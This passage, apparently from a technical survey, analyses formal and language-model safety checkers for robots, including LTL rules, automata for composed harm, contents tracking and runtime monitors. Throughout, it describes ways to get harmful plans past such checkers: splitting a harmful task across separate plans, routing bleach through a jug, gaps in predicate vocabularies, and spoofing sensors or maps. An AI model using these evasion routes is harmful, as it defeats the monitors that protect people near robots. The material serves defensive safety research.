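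The exit is a harder case because the harm comes from staying there. The published example for a doorway requires that if the robot goes there, it eventually does something other than go there. The translator's stated reason was that the robot must leave immediately, but "eventually" sets no deadline. The proposition also stands for a command rather than the robot's position, so a step in which the robot answers a question satisfies the requirement even if the robot is still standing in the doorway. A proposition for the robot's position would fix this mismatch, but the rule would still need a time limit.

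A design review should also compare each function's name with what it does. According to their descriptions, "inspect" and "map_region" move the robot as well as gather information, so banning only goto(region_2) leaves other ways to reach region 2. The designer can fix this with the existing vocabulary by banning every command that leads to the region.

The vocabulary fits surveillance worst. A ban on inspecting people leaves the text of "answer" unrestricted. One of the safe tasks in the disaster-response trials was counting the people in a building. That count and a report on one person's movements would both appear as "answer" unless the proposition includes the text. Even then, the designer would still need a rule that separates acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones.

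Reviews that start from the written rules can miss such gaps. *Soteria* (2026), a framework for software agents that use tools, includes a manual, clause-by-clause check that each rule in a policy has at least one formula. The check covers only rules that can be enforced using the record of tool calls, so it leaves out rules that the vocabulary can't express. A robot's designer could instead start from the harms, describe a harmless execution that resembles each one, and look for a proposition that distinguishes the two. If there is none, the designer at least knows that any formula will be a proxy for the harm.

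### What a proxy costs

RoboGuard's results show that proxies can work. The system stopped the great majority of attacks even though its propositions don't directly express six of the seven behaviours. For example, a robot that can't enter a room with people in it can't carry anything dangerous to them there.

How much harmless work a proxy rule blocks depends on how often that work matches the proxy. Suppose each room in a building is occupied 30% of the time, independently of the others. A ban on entering occupied rooms blocks 30% of single deliveries. A round of five rooms passes only if all five are empty, which happens about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), because RoboGuard discards the whole plan if any step breaks the rule. The same ban would block almost no work in a warehouse at night, but most of a robot's useful work in a hospital.

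The disaster-response trials avoided this problem by leaving out the general rule against harming people, which had produced the ban on approaching them. The robot could triage the people in the building only because that rule was gone. With the same vocabulary, the designers couldn't have let the robot visit an injured person but forbidden the visit when it was carrying something dangerous.

RoboGuard's main trials don't measure this cost because their safe tasks avoided people and tools. RoboGuard instructs the translator to write as many constraints as safety requires without being too conservative, which leaves a language model to decide how much useful work to give up.

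Dantas and colleagues describe a study of software agents handling transactions, in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. They attribute this to the agents looking for other unsafe routes, so the low completion rate doesn't reflect false blocks alone. Still, it shows that a system can block most unsafe actions and be nearly useless. Ray calls a safety certificate vacuous if the checker rejects everything.

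### Adding predicates

Adding a proposition such as "the robot is carrying something that is burning" would give the two trips to the lobby different traces, so one formula could separate them.

In *AutoSpec*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring how much of the harm a given set of predicates covers. They recorded 100 runs of simulated household robots and labelled 52 of them unsafe. Their library of predicates included tests for being near a danger zone, carrying liquid and handling a fragile object. Existing expert-written rules caught 17 of the unsafe runs and raised no false alarms. Software then learned from the labelled runs how to recombine the predicates, and the new rules caught 49, with four false alarms among the 48 safe runs.

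Most of the experts' misses were therefore failures to use the vocabulary, and adding predicates for them would have wasted a designer's effort. The three remaining misses are better candidates for new predicates. Ma and colleagues suggest using such misses to find where the library needs a new predicate, which lets a designer count gaps that would otherwise be hidden.

The 94% is probably too favourable. Ma and colleagues say these results come from held-out runs, but the counts add up to the whole data set. In a separate test that excluded 30% of the tasks from learning, the rules caught 88.9% of unsafe runs, and one alarm in five was false. The kinds of harm they labelled also match the predicates closely. For example, they counted a run as unsafe if the robot carried liquid near electronics, and the library has a predicate for carrying liquid. An attacker would look for harms outside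 these labels.

Each new predicate also needs a reliable source. Ray separates facts that ordinary software can compute, such as the total of past payments, from judgements, such as whether a message contains personal data. A robot can similarly read its own position, but "the load is dangerous" is a judgement. If a camera-based classifier misses one flame in ten, the checker will let through one blowtorch in ten, even though it applies the blowtorch rule correctly to the classifier's reports.

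An attacker can also influence a checker whose predicates come from the user's instruction. *RoboSafe* (2025) infers predicates about the order and timing of actions from that instruction and checks robots against them. This helps when an honest user's task has a hidden hazard, such as a heater that somebody must switch off. But it brings the user's words into the safety check, and RoboGuard's protection depends on keeping them out.

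### Replacing free text with fixed choices

Free text causes a different problem, because the checker may be unable to tell whether text is harmful even when the trace records every word. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a monitor can be exact when the harmful actions form a listed set of symbols and the monitor can observe and stop every action. If the harm lies in delivering a certain kind of text, the monitor must decide whether each string is of that kind, and no monitor can be exact when no algorithm can decide this.

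A designer can avoid this by giving functions typed arguments, which accept only values from a fixed list. "Inspect" might take an object and one of four questions: whether it is present, open, damaged or wet. Each combination of object and question becomes a proposition, so a formula can allow the question about damage and forbid the others. "Answer" might accept only object names, counts, places and yes or no.

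Most of RoboGuard's ten indoor safe tasks would still work after this change, since they involve locating a computer, counting chairs or checking whether a door is closed. "Inspect the plant" fits less well because it doesn't specify what the user wants to know. The robot could also no longer describe anything unexpected, which is one of the main reasons to use a language model.

The payment checker that Wu and colleagues tested already uses fixed forms, but fixed choices can't reveal a user's purpose. "The hammer is on the bench" is the same typed answer whether the user wants to hang a picture or hurt somebody. In the terms of *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a monitor could judge the recipient's next action exactly if it observed that action, but a robot's checker doesn't control the user.

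### Speed, distance and time

Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that LTL may be unsuitable when safety depends critically on the robot's dynamics, and say that RoboGuard could use another specification language. LTL has no built-in way to express how many seconds pass between steps or how fast the robot moves. A designer can add propositions with thresholds, such as "speed is above level 3", as SafeTap's engineers did. But RoboGuard forms its propositions from function calls, which contain no such measurements, and checks them before the robot moves.

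In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) evaluated language models as household robots, checking their plans against LTL formulas and their simulated movements against formulas with more physical detail. The results suggest that a lot can go wrong after a plan passes.

| Model | Plans without a violation | Simulated executions without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.9% | 67.3% |
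| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.9% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 26.9% |

The two columns come from different simulators and tasks, so the gap between them isn't a clean measure of what plan checking misses. In one example, though, a lit candle ended up close to paper, a hazard that appeared only in the simulated execution. Zhan and colleagues attribute many unsafe executions to the exact coordinates models chose and to motion controllers that lack their own safety checks. They left out timed rules and hazards such as heat exposure because current household simulators can't represent them faithfully.

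Signal temporal logic (STL) fits such rules better, because it applies "always" and "eventually" to measured quantities over stretches of time. Two rules for a robot that passes people might be:

- G(clearance ≥ 0.48 m), which keeps the robot at least 48 centimetres from the nearest obstacle or person.
- G(in_doorway → F₍₀,₁₀₎ ¬in_doorway), which requires the robot to leave a doorway within ten seconds of any moment it is there.

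STL gives a margin, called robustness, as well as a verdict. At a clearance of 0.55 metres, the robot satisfies the clearance rule with 0.07 metres to spare. Software can compare possible movements by this margin and choose the safest.

The clearance figure comes from *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026), which learned such rules from recordings of people driving robots along pavements. Its shield predicts the next five steps of each possible action. If the chosen action would break a rule and a person or vehicle is close, the shield switches to the action with the largest margin. In a driving simulator, collisions fell from 14 to 4 and the overall driving score rose slightly. In 1,839 simulated walks among people, 38.1% of one navigation program's runs ended in a collision without the shield and 18.5% with it, while the program's success rate fell by only about one percentage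 point.

They also tested the rules after removing measurements from the vocabulary. Without the signals about pedestrians, the rules caught 33% of social distance violations instead of 90%, but they still caught 97% of clearance violations. Without the count of people nearby, detection of crowding violations fell from 76% to 36%. These results illustrate the indistinguishability argument, since removing a signal mainly reduced detection of the kind of harm it described.

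Even with the full set of measurements, the learned rules flagged only 51.8% of 1,696 contacts with people in the simulator, and they also flagged 22.3% of the periods without contact. In one of five simulated factory missions, the robot hit someone because a dense crowd left it no acceptable route in time. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) explains that, in general, a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls, and the system doesn't control other people's movements.

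Low-level filters work closer to the motors. Huang and colleagues describe rule-based filters that check each action just before execution, and filters based on reachability analysis, which computes the states the robot could enter from its present one and rejects actions that could lead outside a safe set. The simplest version uses the stopping distance

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared needs 1.05 metres to stop. A filter can slow it down whenever a person is closer than that, even if the planner is jailbroken.

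If a filter reliably prevents collisions, a designer no longer needs to ban robots from occupied rooms for that purpose. But the ban also kept the robot from carrying the bomb into those rooms, and the bomb is just as dangerous on a slow robot that keeps its distance from people. A rule that guards against several harms can be dropped only when other safeguards cover all of them.

### A language-model judge beside the checker

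Assessing a robot's load and purpose requires interpreting meaning, so a language-model judge seems a natural complement to the checker. If the judge can only reject plans, RoboGuard's theorem still holds, because every plan that runs must still satisfy the formula, but the judge's false alarms add to the checker's.

Results differ on how many unsafe executions a language-model judge catches. When Zhan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge simulated executions, it recognised 95% of the safe ones but failed on nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either calling them safe or identifying the wrong hazard. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a language model given five labelled examples of each class caught 48 of 52 unsafe household runs, with nine false alarms. The examples may explain part of the difference, as may the physical detail in Zhan and colleagues' executions. Both teams were also promoting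 rule-based alternatives to the language-model judge.

A judge that reads only the trace has the same limitation as the formula, however capable it is. *TRACE* (2026) reports a case in which a user asked an agent to speed up an assembly line. The benchmark labelled the change unsafe, but a trained judge called it safe, and the trace contained no maximum safe speed to check it against. A judge can infer from general knowledge that faster machines are more dangerous, but it can't determine from such a trace whether this machine has exceeded its maximum safe speed.

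The judge can help with the blowtorch only if it has information the checker lacks, such as a camera image of the load. It could help with surveillance by reading the robot's questions and answers before anyone receives them. The user's conversation would be better evidence of purpose than either, but in a jailbreak the attacker writes that conversation, usually to disguise the purpose.

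## Plans whose harm is spread over many steps

A checker whose vocabulary names every action in a plan can still miss harm that lies in the order of the actions. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with unrelated chores in between. A household robot could have a good reason to do any one of these things. This is composed harm, which arises from a sequence of steps that are each permitted alone. A checker can stop it only if a record of the early steps is kept until the last one and a rule connects them.

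### One action at a time

Some guards judge each action separately. *EMBGuard* (2026) trains a model that takes one camera image and one proposed action, and outputs whether the action is risky, what type of risk it poses and which hazard causes it. The model cannot distinguish two situations that have the same image and proposed action. For example, a cup that held bleach an hour ago can look the same as a cup fresh from the dishwasher. This is the blowtorch problem again, except that the missing information is about the past.

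A checker that reads the whole trace has that information, because the trace includes the earlier step of pouring the bleach. RoboGuard reads whole traces, but this helps only if its formulas specify order, and they are mostly bans. A specification made only of bans, such as G ¬a ∧ G ¬b, accepts a plan exactly when every step passes by itself, so it detects composed harm no better than checking each step separately.

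The alternative is to record the history in the state of the world. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) does this in DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks. Each danger is a conditional effect, meaning an action causes harm only if the world is in a certain condition when the robot performs it. For example, serving from a cup could cause harm if the cup contains bleach. Ordinary software, without a language model, then checks whether a plan is feasible and whether it triggers a danger. In this design, checking the final action is enough as long as the simulated state still records that bleach was poured into the cup earlier.

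*RoboSafe* separates contextual risk, where the surroundings make an action dangerous, from temporal risk, where the danger comes from a sequence. Turning on a microwave with a metal fork inside is a contextual risk, and leaving a stove on for too long is a temporal one. The boundary depends on what the software records. If the robot put the fork in the microwave, a checker that records only the robot's actions has to identify the danger from their sequence, while a checker with a list of the microwave's contents can identify it from the current state.

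### The bleach rule as an automaton

Suppose the vocabulary contains pour(bleach, cup), wash(cup) and serve(cup). The designer's rule is that after bleach goes into the cup, the robot must not serve from it until it has washed it:

G(pour(bleach, cup) → (¬serve(cup) W wash(cup)))

The operator W ("weak until") works like U, except that the awaited event need not happen if the condition before it keeps holding. With U, the robot would have to wash the cup before the plan ended, so the checker would reject a plan that leaves a stained cup to soak overnight.

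The automaton for this rule has three states. It starts in "clean", moves to "bleached" when it reads pour(bleach, cup), and returns to "clean" when it reads wash(cup). If it reads serve(cup) while in "bleached", it moves to "violated" and stays there. If it reads serve(cup) while in "clean", it stays in "clean".

| Step | Plan without washing | State | Plan with washing | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
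| Start | | clean | | clean |
| 1 | pour(bleach, cup) | bleached | pour(bleach, cup) | bleached |
| 2 | put(cup, table) | bleached | put(cup, table) | bleached |
| 3 | goto(lounge) | bleached | wash(cup) | clean |
| 4 | serve(cup) | violated | serve(cup) | clean |

Adding unrelated steps between the bleach and the coffee does not help an attacker. The automaton stays in the "bleached" state however many steps there are, because it has to store only one fact. Ten cups need ten copies of the rule, which software can run as ten separate three-state automata.

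Whether a rule catches such a plan depends on the rule's exact form. *RoboSafe* has three templates for rules about sequences. A prerequisite requires some action to have happened before a risky one, an obligation requires a corrective action within a set number of steps, and an adjacency rule requires the response immediately. When a plan breaks one of these rules, the guard inserts the missing action, such as turning off the stove. A prerequisite rule for the cup ("wash before serving") would miss some harmful plans because, as *RoboSafe* describes the template, the required action only has to occur at some earlier point. A plan that washes the cup, pours bleach into it and then serves coffee would pass.

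A designer can sometimes avoid sequence rules by banning a single step. The formula G ¬pour(bleach, cup) stops the plan at its first step, and a translator is less likely to get it wrong than a sequence rule, but it also prevents the robot from soaking a stained cup in bleach. This approach fails when every step is ordinary and necessary. Altaweel and colleagues had a real robot arm carry out a plan to discard a container of medicine by throwing away the box it was in. An operator could hardly ban a household robot from putting things in boxes or throwing boxes away.

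Someone also has to think of the combination in advance. Fifty household substances and objects can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, nearly all of them harmless. A translator that starts from "don't harm anyone" would have to pick out the few dangerous ones.

### A jug between the bleach and the cup

The rule about the cup fails if the robot pours the bleach into a jug and then pours the jug into the cup. The trace contains pour(bleach, jug) and pour(jug, cup) but never pour(bleach, cup), so the automaton stays in the "clean" state and accepts the coffee. Altaweel and colleagues give an example in which the robot pours detergent into a drinking glass and then empties the glass into a coffee maker.

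Writing a rule for every route soon becomes impractical. With ten containers, bleach can reach a served cup by 10 direct routes, 90 routes through one other container and 720 through two others. These counts leave out routes in which liquid returns to a container it has already left.

The better solution is to track contents. For each container x, the software keeps one yes-or-no record, D(x), which means "x may hold bleach", and updates it after every step:

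- **pour(bleach, x)** sets D(x) to true.
- **pour(x, y)** sets D(y) to true if D(x) is true. D(x) stays true, because some residue remains.
- **wash(x)** sets D(x) to false.

The specification then needs only G ¬(serve(x) ∧ D(x)) for each container, which forbids serving x whenever D(x) holds. Because the record stores the relevant history, the formula can refer to present facts alone.

An LTL formula can't replace the record. Suppose one jug holds bleach, a second holds water and a third is empty. With three pours, each followed by a wash, the robot can swap the contents of the first two. Each swap moves the bleach to the other jug, so the first jug is safe only after an odd number of swaps. LTL can't express whether that number is odd or even, so no formula over the pours and washes alone classifies every plan correctly. A designer could still write a cruder rule, for example that after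 any bleach leaves its bottle, the robot serves nothing until it has washed every container.

Keeping the record takes almost no memory. Tracking five substances across 40 containers takes 200 yes-or-no entries, although a single automaton that represented every combination would need about 2^200 states. The larger costs come from the description of the world:

- **Complete effects:** The designer must describe how every function moves substances, including stirring with a spoon, wiping with a sponge and running a dishwasher. One omission breaks the chain.
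- **Spreading marks:** If the robot empties a bleached cup into the sink, the cautious choice is to mark the sink too, and then whatever touches the sink. Without some allowance for dilution, the checker may end up refusing to let the robot serve anything.
- **Stable identities:** The record is useless if the software confuses two identical cups.

*Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes *SafeMem*, a robot planning system that keeps such a record. It builds a graph of the objects that the robot has seen, with edges for relations such as "in", "on" and "near". When the robot puts an object into a container, SafeMem adds an "in" edge, and it keeps objects in the graph after they leave the camera's view. In one of the paper's examples, a robot without this memory waters a plant beside a power strip that it saw earlier but that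 is now out of view.

Li and colleagues tested the system on simulated household tasks in which the robot had a single forward-facing camera. GPT-4o completed 59% of the tasks safely with the graph and 21% without it. Its completion rate regardless of safety barely changed, at 79% with the graph and 75% without. On tasks with a risk of food contamination, the graph raised the rate of safe completion from 17% to 50%. The published rates for each type of hazard are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests each type had only a handful of tasks.

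Two features of *SafeMem* would need to change for it to defend against attackers. When the robot handles an object, the software deletes the recorded relations between that object and anything out of view, because moving the object may have changed them. This makes sense for a relation like "near", but bleach stays in a cup when the cup moves, so records of what a container holds would need an exception. A language model also uses the graph to predict hazards, and a setting lets the planner ignore a share of the model's warnings so that the two don't get stuck. A jailbroken planner could ignore as many warnings as the setting allows.

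### History lost between plans

Checking a whole plan protects against harm spread over the steps of that plan, but not against harm spread over several plans. In RoboGuard's published algorithm, each check takes one plan and one formula, and the automaton starts in its initial state. Suppose a user asks the robot in the morning to soak a cup in bleach and leave it on the table, and in the afternoon asks for coffee in that cup. The morning check ends with the automaton in the "bleached" state, without a violation. The afternoon check starts again in the "clean" state, so the checker accepts that plan too, although it would reject the same steps in a single plan.

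This conclusion comes from reasoning about the published algorithm, not from an experiment. RoboGuard's test robot couldn't pour anything, and the actual software may keep more information between plans than the paper describes. But the theorem doesn't rule out the failure, because it guarantees only that each output on its own satisfies the formula.

An attacker who splits a request this way may not need a jailbreak, since the planner has no reason to refuse either half. The two halves could also come from different people who intend no harm. Harm can also be split across plans within a single task if the planner revises its plan as the robot learns more and the checker treats every revision as a new plan.

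Losing history sometimes makes the checker stricter. Under the rule that the robot must check in at the lobby before it enters the storeroom, the automaton starts in "waiting". If the automaton restarts for each plan, the robot has to check in again every time, which is inconvenient but safe, because the robot only has to regain a permission. Restarting is unsafe when it cancels a prohibition that an earlier step created, such as the one in the bleach rule.

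A related problem arises when the robot's map changes, because RoboGuard's translator then writes new formulas and software builds a new automaton from them. The old state can't simply carry over, because the new automaton may have different states. The translator might also leave out a sequence rule it wrote earlier. If a new room appears on the map between the soaking and the coffee, the checker could lose both the fact that the cup held bleach and the rule that made this fact important.

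### Carrying the history forward

A running monitor repairs the first of these problems. It keeps one automaton state for as long as the robot is in use:

1. The monitor stores the current state, which is "clean" at the start.
2. When a new plan arrives, a copy of the automaton starts from the stored state and reads the plan. If the copy ends in a rejecting state, the plan doesn't run.
3. As the robot works, the monitor updates the stored state with each action that the robot has actually performed.
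4. The next plan starts from that state.

Using a copy of the stored state matters because robots often abandon plans halfway. If the monitor updated the stored state itself with the planned steps, a plan ending in wash(cup) would mark the cup as clean even if the robot stopped before reaching the sink. SafeTap's shield already keeps its state between actions. SELP's automaton also follows a plan step by step and, according to Taheri and colleagues, blocks any next action that would make the formula impossible to satisfy. But SELP takes its formula from a single user command, so it has no bleach rule unless the command contains one.

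The monitor must also detect whether a step worked. If the robot holds the cup under a dry tap, the command wash(cup) appears in the trace but the cup still contains bleach. Judging such outcomes from camera images is difficult. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that the best of thirteen detectors based on vision-language models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 (guessing would score 0.5) on FailBench, a test of judging whether robots' attempts to handle objects had succeeded. A cautious monitor would require stronger evidence to return to "clean" than to move to "bleached".

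Formula progression does the same job by rewriting the specification after each step into a requirement on the rest of the robot's behaviour. The formula a W b is met and disappears if b has just happened. It stays the same if b hasn't happened but a holds. If neither is true, it becomes "false", which means a violation. Let φ stand for the bleach rule.

| Action performed | What remains of the specification |
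|---|---|
| None yet | φ |
| pour(bleach, cup) | φ ∧ (¬serve(cup) W wash(cup)) |
| put(cup, table) | φ ∧ (¬serve(cup) W wash(cup)) |
| Then wash(cup) | φ |
| Or, instead, serve(cup) | false |

The extra term in the second row records the cup's history as a rule about the future. It still applies after the map changes because it doesn't depend on the states of any particular automaton. If the translator writes a new specification φ′, software can join φ′ to the extra term with "and", and the ban on serving from the cup stays in force even if φ′ has no bleach rule. This works only if the names stay the same. If the mapping software renames the cup after an update, the extra term refers to an object that is no longer in the map.

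Neither method helps if the translator writes the bleach rule only after the robot has poured the bleach. The software can handle this by logging everything the robot does and running each new automaton over the log before checking the next plan. Replay time grows only linearly with the log's length. But if the robot visited the workshop yesterday and the translator bans the workshop today, replaying the log puts the automaton in the "violated" state, and the checker rejects every later plan. A designer would have to replay the log for rules about order and start the automata for bans in their initial state.

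Old prohibitions also need a way to end. If a person washes the cup by hand while the robot is in another room, the monitor will still stop the robot from serving from it. Somebody must be able to correct the record, but it can't be just anyone talking to the robot, since an attacker could falsely claim to have washed the cup. RoboGuard keeps users' words away from the translator for the same reason. The operator could make corrections through a separate channel.

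### Joining programs that each passed

Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) published a theorem that appears to make all this unnecessary. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, they had a language model write robot programs, converted each program into an automaton and tested it against safety rules with a model checker, which examines every possible run. In one case, GPT-4o-mini wrote a program for a right turn that stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again. The model checker found the run in which a second pedestrian arrives, which a few test drives could easily have missed.

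Yang and colleagues then claim that programs that pass individually also satisfy the rules when a robot runs them one after another. This would save a lot of computation, because nobody would have to check the long combined program. The theorem has two conditions:

- Each program satisfies the rule by itself.
- The join is harmless. For any history that hasn't yet broken the rule, adding the last step of one program and the first step of the next doesn't break it.

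The bleach plan meets both conditions. Program 1 pours bleach into the cup and puts the cup on the table, which satisfies the rule because it never serves anything. Program 2 pours coffee into the cup and serves it, which satisfies the rule because it never touches bleach. The last step of program 1, put(cup, table), and the first step of program 2, pour(coffee, cup), don't serve anything, so neither can break the rule, whatever steps came before. But the combined program serves coffee from a cup containing bleach.

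The theorem is therefore false in the general form Yang and colleagues state. In their proof, they assume the rest of program 2 is safe because program 2 is safe when it runs alone, but whether serve(cup) is safe depends on what happened before program 2 began. The theorem does hold for rules that concern only two consecutive steps, because joining the programs creates only one new pair of steps, which the second condition covers. All seven rules that Yang and colleagues used are of this kind or simpler. The main example forbids the robot from driving in the step after it sees a pedestrian. Their robot followed that rule throughout a long drive assembled from verified programs, as expected from the restricted theorem.

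RuleGraph, built by Taheri and colleagues, also merges partial plans, but they made the more cautious assumption that safe partial plans might break a rule when placed one after another. A language model therefore always writes a new plan from the parts, and a judge checks it again.

With a small change, the software can reuse earlier results without this error. It checks each program from every state the rule's automaton might be in when the program starts, and records the automaton's state when the program ends.

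| Program | Starting from "clean" | Starting from "bleached" |
|---|---|---|
| Put bleach in the cup and set it on the table | bleached | bleached |
| Wash the cup | clean | clean |
| Serve coffee in the cup | clean | violated |

The software checks a sequence of programs by looking up one table entry for each program in turn. Bleach followed by coffee moves the state from "clean" to "bleached" to "violated". With a wash in between, the sequence ends in "clean". The table has one entry for each combination of program and state, so its size does not depend on the length of the sequence.

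Yang and colleagues' method would also catch the problem if the robot had a contamination sensor. They check each program against every combination of sensor readings, so program 2 would fail unless it read that sensor before serving. This again requires a reliable source of information about contamination.

### How well language models find scattered harm

Altaweel and colleagues built a data set called HarmPlan, the most direct test of composed harm. They took 750 harmless plans from VirtualHome, a household simulator, and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them. Fifty are direct and take 4 to 6 actions, such as putting paper on a stove and switching it on. The other 41 are "consequential" and take 6 to 13 actions to produce their effect, as with the detergent in the coffee maker. The behaviours cover fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, loss of important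 items, and poisoning or contamination.

The data set has three levels of difficulty. In easy plans, the harmful actions are direct behaviours that appear together at the start or end. Medium and hard plans use consequential behaviours and put harmless actions between the harmful ones. Medium plans have two to four of these harmless actions, and hard plans have at least five. Altaweel and colleagues ran the finished plans in the simulator to confirm that a robot could carry them out.

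They then asked six language models to identify the harmful plans. In the simplest version, the model reads the whole plan and a description of the house at once. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the model flags. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Recall | False alarms per 100 harmful plans in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 7 |
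| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 3 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 78.7% | 6 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 53.2% | 5 |
| Phi-4 | 50.7% | 5 |

For the three models with the lowest recall, recall also fell as the harmful steps moved further apart. This is the clearest contrast with the automaton, whose verdict doesn't depend on spacing. Removing objects the plan never uses from the description of the house raised these models' recall by up to about 30% on medium and hard plans, so the unused objects account for part of their difficulty.

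PROTEA, the full defence, judges the plan one action at a time. For each action, a language model receives the current state of the house and the list of earlier actions, and decides whether the action is malicious. If the action passes, a second language-model call predicts how it changes the house, and the software stores the result for the next step. This is contents tracking with a language model updating the record. PROTEA improved recall for the three weaker models, even on hard plans.

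For the other three models, step-by-step judging left recall about the same or slightly lower. False alarms per 100 harmful plans rose from 7 to 43 for Grok-3-mini, from 3 to 28 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 10 to 22 for GPT-4o-mini. The models treated walking towards a rubbish bin as malicious before the robot had thrown anything away. They also flagged switching on a light after switching off another, and throwing out clean towels, which is wasteful but harmless. Judging every step gives a model many chances to wrongly flag a harmless plan. If it has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless step, it will stop about 26% of harmless 30-step plans (1 − 0.99^30).

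Judging a safe 30-step plan step by step also takes about 60 language-model calls, compared with one for judging the whole plan. Ordinary software could replace half of these calls by working out the effects of actions such as pouring a glass into a coffee maker. This would also remove the risk that the second call leaves out what is in the glass.

HarmPlan has limits as evidence about plan checkers. Altaweel and colleagues compared only versions of their own language-model judge and didn't run a formal checker on the data. They argue that formal methods need carefully defined rules and domain knowledge, which often don't exist and transfer poorly to new settings. This is a fair objection to writing 91 separate rules, but it applies less to tracking what containers hold, since one mechanism could cover the detergent, the fork in the microwave and the medicine in the box. The models are no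 longer the strongest available, and each judged every plan only once. All the harmful steps are also in a single plan, so the results don't cover harm split across several plans.

### Long instructions with a harmful part

Taheri and colleagues tested longer instructions when they compared RuleGraph with RoboGuard, SafePlan and a language-model judge. Their test set, Compound, has 97 instructions for a simulated robot. They used real building layouts and added hazardous objects to them. The robot has nine skills, such as grabbing an object, putting it into a container and switching on a device. Most of the instructions combine ordinary chores with one harmful task, and a minority are wholly harmful.

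RuleGraph tries to remove the harmful part and carry out the rest. Language models do nearly all the work:

1. One call splits the instruction into parts, and another judges each part in the context of the whole.
2. The judge also looks for parts that are harmless separately but dangerous together, and removes the smallest group whose removal breaks the combination. If it can't identify such a group, it removes every part of the combination.
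3. The system derives a safe goal from the parts that are left.
4. It writes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule and then merges the plans in stages. A judge checks every version, and never sees the planner's justification, so a persuasive explanation can't influence it.

Ordinary software checks only that each action is physically possible, for example that the robot's hand is empty before it grabs something.

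The table gives the results for Compound as counts out of 97, converted from the published percentages. A task counts as a success if the robot completes every legitimate part and does nothing harmful, or refuses the task entirely when there is no legitimate part.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Successful tasks | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Language-model judge | 14 (14.43%) | 18 (18.56%) | 65 |
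| RoboGuard | 9 (9.28%) | 16 (16.49%) | 72 |
| SafePlan | 5 (5.15%) | 19 (19.59%) | 73 |
| RuleGraph | 0 | 81 (83.51%) | 16 |

RoboGuard's task score is low mostly because it is designed to discard a whole plan, even when half of the instruction is harmless. The nine successful attacks are more serious. Their rate is slightly higher than the 4 in 70 that Taheri and colleagues found with RoboGuard's own requests, but samples this small could differ that much by chance.

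In one of RoboGuard's failures, the instruction asked the robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. The translator wrote the sequence rule G ¬switchoff(oven), which forbids turning the oven off, and the checker accepted the whole plan. One correct rule would require the robot to switch the oven off at some point after switching it on, and the vocabulary contained everything needed to write it.

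In another case, the instruction had the robot disable a carbon monoxide detector by removing it from its outlet. The translator forbade switching the detector off but not unplugging it, and it required the detector to end up on the closet shelf, where the attacker wanted it. That requirement is hard to reconcile with RoboGuard's design, in which the translator never receives the user's request. Taheri and colleagues don't explain how the destination got into the formula. If their version of RoboGuard gave the translator the instruction, its scores would make the original design look weaker than it is.

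No attack succeeded against RuleGraph in 97 attempts, but a true success rate of up to about 3% is still consistent with that result. Taheri and colleagues ran their adaptive attack only on RoboGuard's shorter requests, so nobody has shown what an attacker who can see RuleGraph's decisions could do with long instructions. They also don't report how many of the 97 instructions combine harmless parts into something harmful. Most contain a task that is harmful in itself, surrounded by chores, which tests whether a defence can find a bad step in a long list. None can involve the bleach and cup example, because the robot has no skill for pouring.

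When Taheri and colleagues replaced RuleGraph's separate plans for each rule with one plan for all the rules, attacks succeeded in 2 of 97 cases and tasks succeeded in 65. The difference in attacks from the full system could easily be chance, so the low attack rate probably comes more from the early stages, where the system splits up the instruction and looks for dangerous combinations, than from the separate plans. The full system completed all 40 wholly safe instructions it was given.

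RuleGraph and PROTEA both rely on a language model's judgement about whether a sequence is harmful, so neither offers a guarantee like RoboGuard's theorem.

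## Tests with deceived sensors and altered missions

Every defence described so far assumes that the robot's information about its surroundings is true and that its orders are legitimate. An attacker who falsifies either one can get a harmful plan past a checker even if the formula is well written.

### A person missing from the map

Suppose a technician is in the storeroom of the three-room building, and a jailbroken planner tries to drive the robot into her. RoboGuard's translator can apply the rule against harming people by banning the robot, for each person on the map, from the region where the map places that person. Whether the plan goto(lobby), goto(storeroom) passes then depends on the map.

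| What the map shows | Formula | Verdict on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The technician in the storeroom | G ¬goto(storeroom) | Rejects |
| The technician in the workshop | G ¬goto(workshop) | Accepts |
| No technician | No ban | Accepts |

In the last row the translator has made no mistake. It wrote a ban for every person on the map, and there were none.

RoboGuard builds its propositions from the map, so when the technician is missing from it, there is no inspect(technician) proposition, and a designer writing the formula by hand couldn't refer to her either. A hand-written ban on the storeroom would still work, since it doesn't depend on detecting anyone.

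Ravichandran and colleagues expect this kind of failure from a compromised world model. In their physical trial, the ban on approaching a person appeared only after the mapping software added that person, so an attacker who stops the software from recognising people keeps the robot in its initial, unconstrained state.

Attackers can deceive the sensors that robots use. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, describes attacks that make object detectors overlook stop signs, and laser signals that make LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, register obstacles that don't exist. Hand-written rules that rely on sensor readings are also vulnerable. SafeTap's shield limits a robot's speed on slippery ground, but if an attacker makes the terrain sensor report dry ground, the shield permits a higher speed and its proof remains valid.

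### Blurred and falsified camera images

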